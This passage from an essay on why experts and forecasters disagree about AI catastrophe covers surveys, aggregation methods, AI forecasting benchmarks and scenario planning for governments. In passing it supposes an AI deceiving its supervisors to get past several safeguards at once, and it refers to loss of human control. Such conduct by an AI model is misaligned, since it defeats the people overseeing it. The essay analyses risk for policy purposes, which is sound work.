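Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry. People who are already worried probably read more about AI safety than people who find the subject silly. A job can also produce both the knowledge and the worry. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through an AI safety fellowship. They knew the vocabulary because of their work and had probably chosen that work because they were worried, so they could account for much of the correlation.

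Field tested for a cause by randomly giving each participant either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article, then asking about their beliefs again. The warnings had no clear effect. This was a weak test, since each text took less than five minutes to read. But the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and their median estimate of the risk rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Ignorance can't explain why these sceptics dismissed the risk, though it may explain why some AI researchers do.

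Sceptics could make a similar complaint about the other side. The safety researchers in Field's survey were somewhat less familiar with standard machine learning methods than other experts were.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

A survey from University College London seems to show that AI researchers worry little about extinction. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that her team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. The most common concerns were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

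Yet in the 2024 survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Both results can be true, because a researcher might think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe later this century and still worry most about fake videos before the next election. The London survey measured what comes to mind first, so it can't show how many researchers think catastrophe is likely. But a direct question about extinction makes everyone consider it, including people who would never have raised it themselves.

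The choice of categories also affects the London result. Karanam's team counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. If nobody was counted in more than one of these four categories, they would total 10.4%, about the same as malicious use.

The format of the answer can matter far more. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The effect is probably much smaller among experts who already have a view and superforecasters who are used to small probabilities. Even so, another survey wouldn't necessarily reproduce a median of 3%.

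Self-selection is a separate problem. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in threats to humanity. The London survey has a broader sample, but its respondents also chose to take part, so we can't infer from any of these surveys what the whole profession believes.

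### Where the burden of proof falls

The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on most continents. They assumed that sharing the planet with something much more intelligent would be dangerous unless someone could show otherwise. Field found a similar division between experts who saw future AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

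A starting point can produce almost the entire gap. Suppose extinction requires ten separate things to go wrong, and each has a 50% chance of doing so:

0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that survival requires ten separate things to go right, and each has a 97% chance:

1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26%

These numbers are invented, but they come very close to the two groups' starting medians of 0.10% and 25%. Each calculation looks careful, and neither requires an absurd belief about any single step. But both assume that the steps are independent, which is doubtful. For example, an AI that could deceive its supervisors might get past several safeguards at once, and one early accident might alarm a government into fixing several weaknesses.

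Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about which side should have to prove its case. One suggested that the concerned group needed longer arguments because sceptics can point out that no technology has ever killed everyone, while the concerned have to explain why the future will be different. Another replied that this doesn't excuse them, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He thought an argument that can't persuade people chosen for their accurate forecasts is probably not good enough. He added that safety researchers have an unusual incentive to believe AI could be catastrophic, since that would make their work some of the most important in history.

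That reply is strong evidence against confidence in a figure like 25%, but less convincing as support for 0.1%. Our survival so far is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe a history in which humanity had died out. The superforecasters also earned their reputation mostly on questions where the past was a good guide, and the dispute is about whether it is a good guide to AI risk.

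### Can short-term accuracy settle the question?

Accuracy on near-term forecasts gives little reason so far to trust one group over the other. Superforecasters and experts scored about equally well on the XPT questions that have resolved, and the experts did slightly better on AI. The XPT's extinction question covered 78 years, but Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on forecasting skill covers questions less than two years ahead. They cite a study by Tetlock and others in which experts still beat simple base rates on some questions over 25 years, though their forecasts were much less accurate than over two years.

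A short-term forecast is useful evidence about the long term only if it tests part of the argument. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would, by 2030, require AI systems to be tested before release, and the median sceptic gave 10%. One group's forecast will prove much more accurate, but the median participant on each side said the answer wouldn't change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The METR question, to which the concerned group gave a 25% chance and the sceptics 1%, is a better test because it concerns behaviour that the concerned group's argument predicts.

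Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 0.4% chance and another gives it 3%. The first gives survival a 99.6% chance and the second gives it 97%. If humanity survives, the evidence favours the first forecaster by a factor of

0.996 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1.03

If humanity survives, someone who had thought the two forecasters equally credible should give the 0.4% forecast about a 50.7% chance of being right, and the 3% forecast the remainder. Humanity would have to survive more than 100 independent tests like this to favour the lower forecast by a factor of 20. Even if the forecasts were 0.12% and 20%, survival would favour the lower one by a factor of only 1.25. Extinction would be much stronger evidence, favouring the 3% forecast over the 0.4% forecast by 7.5 to 1, but no one would be alive to use it.

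### Should governments use these probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who criticise exaggerated claims about AI, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A trustworthy probability can come from a record of similar cases, from a well-tested theory or from the judgement of people with proven skill at that kind of forecast. They think none of these is available for human extinction caused by AI, so a number such as 3% expresses a feeling with misleading precision.

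The evidence from the XPT mostly supports them. The forecasters argued for months without their estimates converging, and their accuracy can't be scored in time to help. The disagreement could also greatly affect policy. With a world population of eight billion, a 3% chance of extinction means 240 million expected deaths, and a 0.38% chance means about 30 million. One sceptic in the 2023 study began at one in a billion, or eight expected deaths. A government that used these figures in an ordinary cost-benefit calculation could justify almost any policy by choosing which forecaster to use.

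But the objection applies equally to low estimates. A government that does nothing because it considers the risk negligible is also relying on an estimate, and that estimate is no better tested than the 3% figure.

Ajeya Cotra, who is very concerned about existential risk from AI, was more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor than most people who share her concern. In *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026), she compares science to a court that excludes hearsay even when it is true. Strict rules about evidence make science slow, but they let people with different starting points agree on something. She fears that governments that relaxed these rules would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI thoughtfully.

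She also thinks the same rules have "a serious chance of getting us killed". In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the planet would warm from carbon dioxide released by human activity, and by her count scientists took about 80 years to reach a consensus. AI is changing much faster than that, and she points to the trouble METR had repeating its programming trial with newer tools.

Cotra proposes gathering evidence faster. People no longer argue about whether anyone will build AI agents or connect them to the internet, as they once did. She hopes that scientists can agree on enough facts about AI's dangers to justify serious technical standards in time. This is the most promising way to make progress on the dispute, because it replaces some of the argument about starting points with things people can observe. But she doesn't estimate how likely it is to work. The 2023 study also gives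 reason for doubt, since many of the facts its participants expected to learn by 2030 would hardly have changed their views.

Another approach is to ask for more than one number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. From those three sides, you might estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But you know only that at least one of the six sides has a star and that at most four do. Lohn calls the 1/6 "belief" and the 4/6 "plausibility", and the difference between them shows how much you don't know.

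Lohn suggests dividing an expert's view of AI catastrophe into certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who is 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety might state a probability of 25%. So might an expert who is 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of safety and 99.6% ignorant. A minister who hears only "25%" can't tell these experts apart, although more research would probably be much more valuable if the second one is right. Lohn's method shows how much an expert doesn't know, but it can't determine how much a government should spend to guard against a plausible catastrophe with little evidence for or against it.

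Some decisions don't require people to agree on the probability of catastrophe. One of the 2023 sceptics thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy, because both are far too high. Asking people how much risk they consider acceptable can reveal this kind of agreement. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that over half of respondents put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at or above the level they considered acceptable. They answered before the attack on Hugging Face became public. Two of those respondents could put the risk at 0.1% and 20% and still both call it unacceptable. They might both support stricter testing of new models, but they would be much less likely to agree on halting AI development for ten years.

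## How should a decision maker combine different kinds of expertise?

A minister deciding whether to halt AI development for ten years has to deal with advisers from different fields who give her different probabilities. She has no time to learn machine learning or virology, so she can believe one adviser, combine their estimates, or look for a plan that works whichever adviser is right.

### Picking an expert to believe

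Plato's Socrates wondered whether an ordinary person could tell a real doctor from a fake one. Goldman's philosophy paper *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a non-expert can use to judge experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* gives policy makers much the same list in the form of questions to ask.

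Arguments are hard to use because only specialists can check most of the steps in a technical argument. But a non-expert can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman counts that as some evidence that the first knows more. When Ezra Klein raised the Hugging Face attack with Jensen Huang, for example, any listener could tell that "don't ship the product" didn't address it. However, a quick, smooth answer may only show practice at debating. The test also fails when both sides are well prepared. After eight weeks of argument in 2023, the sceptics and the concerned group could mostly state each other's best arguments, so a minister listening to them would probably have found them evenly matched.

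Counting how many experts agree works only if they form their views independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence to his own opinion. If each expert endorses 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, each independent endorsement doubles the odds that a claim is true, and ten of them multiply the odds by 1,024. If nine of the ten experts copy the first, the odds only double. AI safety researchers have often read the same few authors, and colleagues at an AI company hear the same internal claims, so the minister should expect ten endorsements from such a group to multiply the odds by something between 2 and 1,024.

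The count also depends on who chose the experts. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, writes that his own forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected a greater transformation from AI than the XPT superforecasters did. Both groups had good records on short-term questions. A minister who consulted "the best forecasters" would have got a different answer depending on which group she asked.

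Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners award them to people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder understands how models learn. But no examiners have tested anyone's ability to predict what AI will do to society, so the doctorate is much weaker evidence of that ability.

The minister can use experts' interests to decide which of their claims about AI risk to check first. Interests are a poor way to choose between the experts themselves, because excluding everyone with a stake in the issue would leave her with hardly anyone to ask.

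Track records are especially useful because non-experts can eventually check claims they couldn't have judged when the experts made them. Few people could judge in 2025 whether AI was close to proving a famous conjecture, but anyone can later look up whether it did. For rare disasters, though, the wait may be too long. In Sempere's example, a great catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, so there is an even chance that none will happen for 34 years.

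### Averaging the numbers

Suppose the minister ends up trusting two advisers equally. One puts the risk at 0.5% and the other at 10%. The ordinary average is 5.25%. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

Odds: 0.005 ÷ 0.995 ≈ 0.00503, and 0.10 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.111

Geometric mean: √(0.00503 × 0.111) ≈ 0.0236

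Back to a probability: 0.0236 ÷ 1.0236 ≈ 2.3%

So the same two opinions give a risk of 5.25% or 2.3%, depending on a choice that most ministers would leave to an assistant.

The ordinary average makes sense if the minister thinks one adviser is right about how the world works but can't tell which. She then faces an even chance that the risk is 10% or 0.5%, so her overall estimate is 5.25%. The geometric mean is better if both advisers are making noisy estimates from much the same evidence, and each is as likely to put the odds five times too high as five times too low. The dispute over AI catastrophe looks more like the first case, because the two sides disagree about whether powerful AI would be dangerous at all.

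The geometric mean also gives extremely confident people a lot of influence. If the minister combines Huang's 0% with Hinton's 10%, the ordinary average is 5% but the geometric mean is zero, and it would stay at zero if she added a hundred more people who agreed with Hinton. One sceptic's first estimate in the 2023 study was one in a billion, and the geometric mean of that and 10% is about 0.001%.

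When advisers agree, neither averaging method makes the group more confident than its members, although sometimes the group should be. Suppose two advisers start from even odds, look at completely separate evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Each one's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they have odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%, but both averages stay at 70%. The Good Judgment Project's algorithm pushed its combined forecasts towards 0% or 100% partly for this reason. If the advisers had read the same papers, 70% would be about right, and pushing it higher would count the evidence twice.

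### Weighting experts by test questions

Both averages give the advisers equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Organisers have used it on subjects including nuclear accidents, volcanoes and melting ice sheets.

The experts first answer ten or more questions from their field whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle value and a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer. Over 20 questions, about one answer should fall below a well-calibrated expert's range, nine between the bottom and the middle value, nine between the middle value and the top, and one above. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by chance by at least as much as the expert did.

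| | Below the range | Lower part | Upper part | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| First expert | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Second expert | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | about 0.000001 |

The organisers then multiply this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, because an expert could otherwise score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The second expert above would have almost no influence on the result, however eminent she was, because the right answers fell outside her ranges 12 times in 20 when she expected two.

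In a 2017 paper, Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that had used the method. The weighted forecasts beat equal weighting in 32 studies when scored on the same test questions that had set the weights. That test favors the weighted forecasts, so Colson and Cooke also set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the results on the rest. Weighting still did better in 26 studies, while equal weighting did better in seven. The advantage of weighting came from giving much narrower ranges, and on the held-back questions it was somewhat less well calibrated than the equal-weighted average. This is good evidence for the method, although Cooke is not a neutral judge of it.

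AI risk already offers some suitable test questions, such as how many beginners would finish the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial. The virologists whose estimates were closest would deserve more weight on the next question about what beginners can do in a laboratory. They wouldn't necessarily deserve more weight on whether AI will deceive its developers, and no set of test questions resembles the question of human extinction. Cooke's method is therefore much better suited to estimating separate steps in a harm pathway than the total risk.

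### What 272 specialists thought

In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND devised in the 1950s, experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's reasons, and answer again. The method does not test the experts. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the repeated rounds remove disagreements that arise because experts read a question differently.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI specialists to rate 24 risks over the next five years, in three rounds in late 2025. The panel estimated that 18 of the risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. With what the study called pragmatic mitigations, the panel still put five risks above 10% and all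 24 above 5%.

A minister should be careful with these startling numbers. A "catastrophe" in this study meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. American regulators value a life saved at roughly $10 million, so a million deaths would be about 100 times as bad as the financial threshold. The study's figures are much higher than the XPT's partly because the XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity.

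The figures are also averages across the panel. If nine people say 1% and one says 91%, the average is 10%, although nobody believes anything close to that. The separate risks are hard to combine, too. If all 24 were independent, a 5% chance for each would imply a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030, even with the mitigations. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of the risks overlap, so the chance should be lower, but a minister can't calculate it from the separate figures.

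In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues write that their numbers summarise belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". In a Delphi study, an expert whose earlier forecasts had all failed would count as much as one whose forecasts had all succeeded. The statistical range around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion. The true frequency could be far outside that range.

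The ranking is more useful than the percentages, because a panel that exaggerates every risk by the same factor will still put the risks in the right order. The specialists placed dangerous capabilities, developer competition, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information at the top. They thought the developers of general AI models and the bodies that govern them had most responsibility for reducing the risks, while users and the public were most exposed. A minister could sensibly use these judgments to decide which specialists to call in next, and then ask them for forecasts precise enough to score.

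### Can AI supply the forecasting skill?

Few people have both specialist knowledge and a record of accurate forecasts. If an AI model could forecast as well as a superforecaster, a minister could give every virologist on her advisory panel a cheap forecasting partner.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. "Dataset" questions ask how regularly published figures, such as share prices, will change. "Market" questions come from public forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. In the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points, and the institute expected AI to draw level around November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that this had probably happened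 already.

The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the one on the leaderboard would arise by chance about 41% of the time. Equal skill is therefore plausible but not proven, because the test may be too weak to detect a difference.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, objected at once. Its *Not So Fast* says that the superforecasters in the comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating. They did not answer the same questions as the newest AI systems, so the institute has to estimate how hard each set was, and it accepts that this estimate gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment also complains that many questions are easy to look up and unlike those its clients ask. The strongest of these objections is that the superforecasters worked largely alone, since teamwork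 was one of the clearest causes of accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's experiments.

Another problem is that ForecastBench shows AI systems the current market price on market questions. The forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices, so it was doing little more than copying them. Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had reliably beaten it. That weakens the case for AI forecasters, but it is also a problem for Good Judgment, because the superforecasters' median had not reliably beaten the price either.

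Metaculus runs a competition that avoids some of these faults. Its "Pros", people with excellent records on the site, answer the same questions as the AI systems over the same months. The Pros can discuss the questions with each other, and the AI systems can't see their forecasts. The table shows how the ten best AI systems have done as a team against the Pros. A score of −10 means the Pros typically gave about 10% more probability to the actual outcome than the AI team did.

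| Season | AI team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026) published the last figure in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December and found no statistically significant difference between the teams. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual AI system, but the human team's lead has almost gone, in a live contest where the AI systems couldn't copy the people they were competing against. This is better evidence than the ForecastBench result, and it addresses the complaint about the old human baseline.

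It doesn't address the complaint about short-range questions. The spring questions all resolved by May 2026, within about five months of the start. They included how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. An AI system that does well on these questions has shown the same skill that superforecasters showed in the Good Judgment Project, but we lack evidence of how well either can forecast distant and unprecedented events.

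*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) accepts that AI now matches top human forecasters on ordinary questions and lists what it has yet to prove. One item is conditional forecasting, such as estimating how likely a serious cyberattack would be with and without a government requirement to test AI before release. Ministers need this from forecasters more than anything else. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A harder problem is telling causation from correlation. Governments may impose testing just when danger is rising, so attacks could be more common in years with testing even if testing prevents some of them.

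The other item is AI progress itself. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. AI forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress as humans do, so adding them to a human panel would have made it look more unanimous without making it more accurate.

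The Metaculus results are also relevant to panels of people. The top ten AI systems scored −0.3 in the summer as a team, but all 274 together scored −12.1. Averaging removes errors only if the added forecasters are good enough and make different mistakes. Metaculus could pick the best ten because it had first scored them on separate questions. A government that averages the answers of 300 experts without such scores may well do worse than if it had first spent a few months testing them.

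For now, AI forecasters look most useful for the many short-range questions that come up while a policy is in effect. Alexander says that hiring a superforecasting team for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI system could update hundreds of forecasts overnight on chip exports, new laws or the next models' test results. The minister should track the AI's accuracy on her own questions, because a good average score on questions about Tesla deliveries is weak evidence that it can forecast anything else.

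### Planning without an agreed number

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods of forecasting general AI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They concluded that AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast, but "there is no empirical basis for weighting them". Their source for this is a 2015 book, which predates the XPT and LEAP. The conclusion still looks right for general AI, because nobody has a scored forecast of its arrival. Specialists did slightly better on the XPT's four AI questions, but those were about test scores and a mathematics contest.

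Language models drafted most of the report, and the RAND team checked it but missed at least one old mistake. The report repeats Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, years after they had agreed that it was wrong. The mistake doesn't affect the report's main advice, but it does show that people can keep repeating a convenient finding about experts long after it has been corrected.

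Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several futures instead of looking for the right date for general AI's arrival. Defence planners similarly work out what they would do in a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Some measures, such as hiring people who can test AI models, are worth having whether general AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Others, such as strict emergency rules, make sense only if it is close.

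For the second group, RAND recommends agreeing in advance on observable events that would make the government review its plans, such as AI completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. RAND doesn't want these events to trigger a response automatically, because AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and people argued about what each one meant even after it happened. That is sensible, but a government that promises only to review its plans could do so indefinitely. Naming the official who must publish a decision within, say, 60 days would help prevent this.

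Different policies also need different triggers. Safety rules should take effect when a dangerous ability first appears in a company's laboratory. Help for people who lose their jobs can wait for signs in the labour market, if the government has already built the system for paying them. This assumes there is time to watch and respond. Sarma and colleagues admit that if general AI arrives within a few years, much of the preparation won't be ready.

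With this kind of plan, the minister no longer needs anyone to tell her the year. She relies more on pathway specialists to write scenarios that could happen, and on testers who can tell whether AI has passed a trigger or has only done well on an exam. The testers also need access to AI companies' records, because a trigger is of little use if the company it would restrict controls the measurement. Only the companies have good records of how much of their research AI does, and Anthropic removed much of the best evidence from METR's published study of the question.

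An invented example shows how much a decision can depend on people who don't forecast catastrophe. Suppose the minister has three options, and a dangerous kind of AI will either arrive soon or not. The table gives the loss, in billions of dollars, for each combination of option and outcome.

| Option | If it arrives soon | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Build testing and emergency teams | 30 | 2 |
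| Restrict AI heavily now | 20 | 25 |

Building the teams has the lowest expected loss for any probability between about 3% and 70%. An adviser who says 5% and one who says 60% should both recommend it, so the minister doesn't need them to resolve their disagreement.

The advisers who said 0.5% and 10% still disagree, and the pooled figures of 2.3% and 5.25% fall on opposite sides of the 3% line. But waiting would be the worse mistake. If the minister builds the teams and the right probability was 0.5%, her expected loss is about $1.6 billion higher than if she had waited. If she waits and it was 10%, her expected loss is $5.2 billion higher than if she had built them.

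All of this depends on the 30 in the table, an estimate of how well the teams would work. If the teams would cut the loss only from 100 to 90, building them would be better than waiting only if the probability were above about 17%, and both advisers should tell her to wait. Neither adviser is likely to know which figure is right. The people most likely to know are safety engineers, emergency planners and officials who have run such teams.
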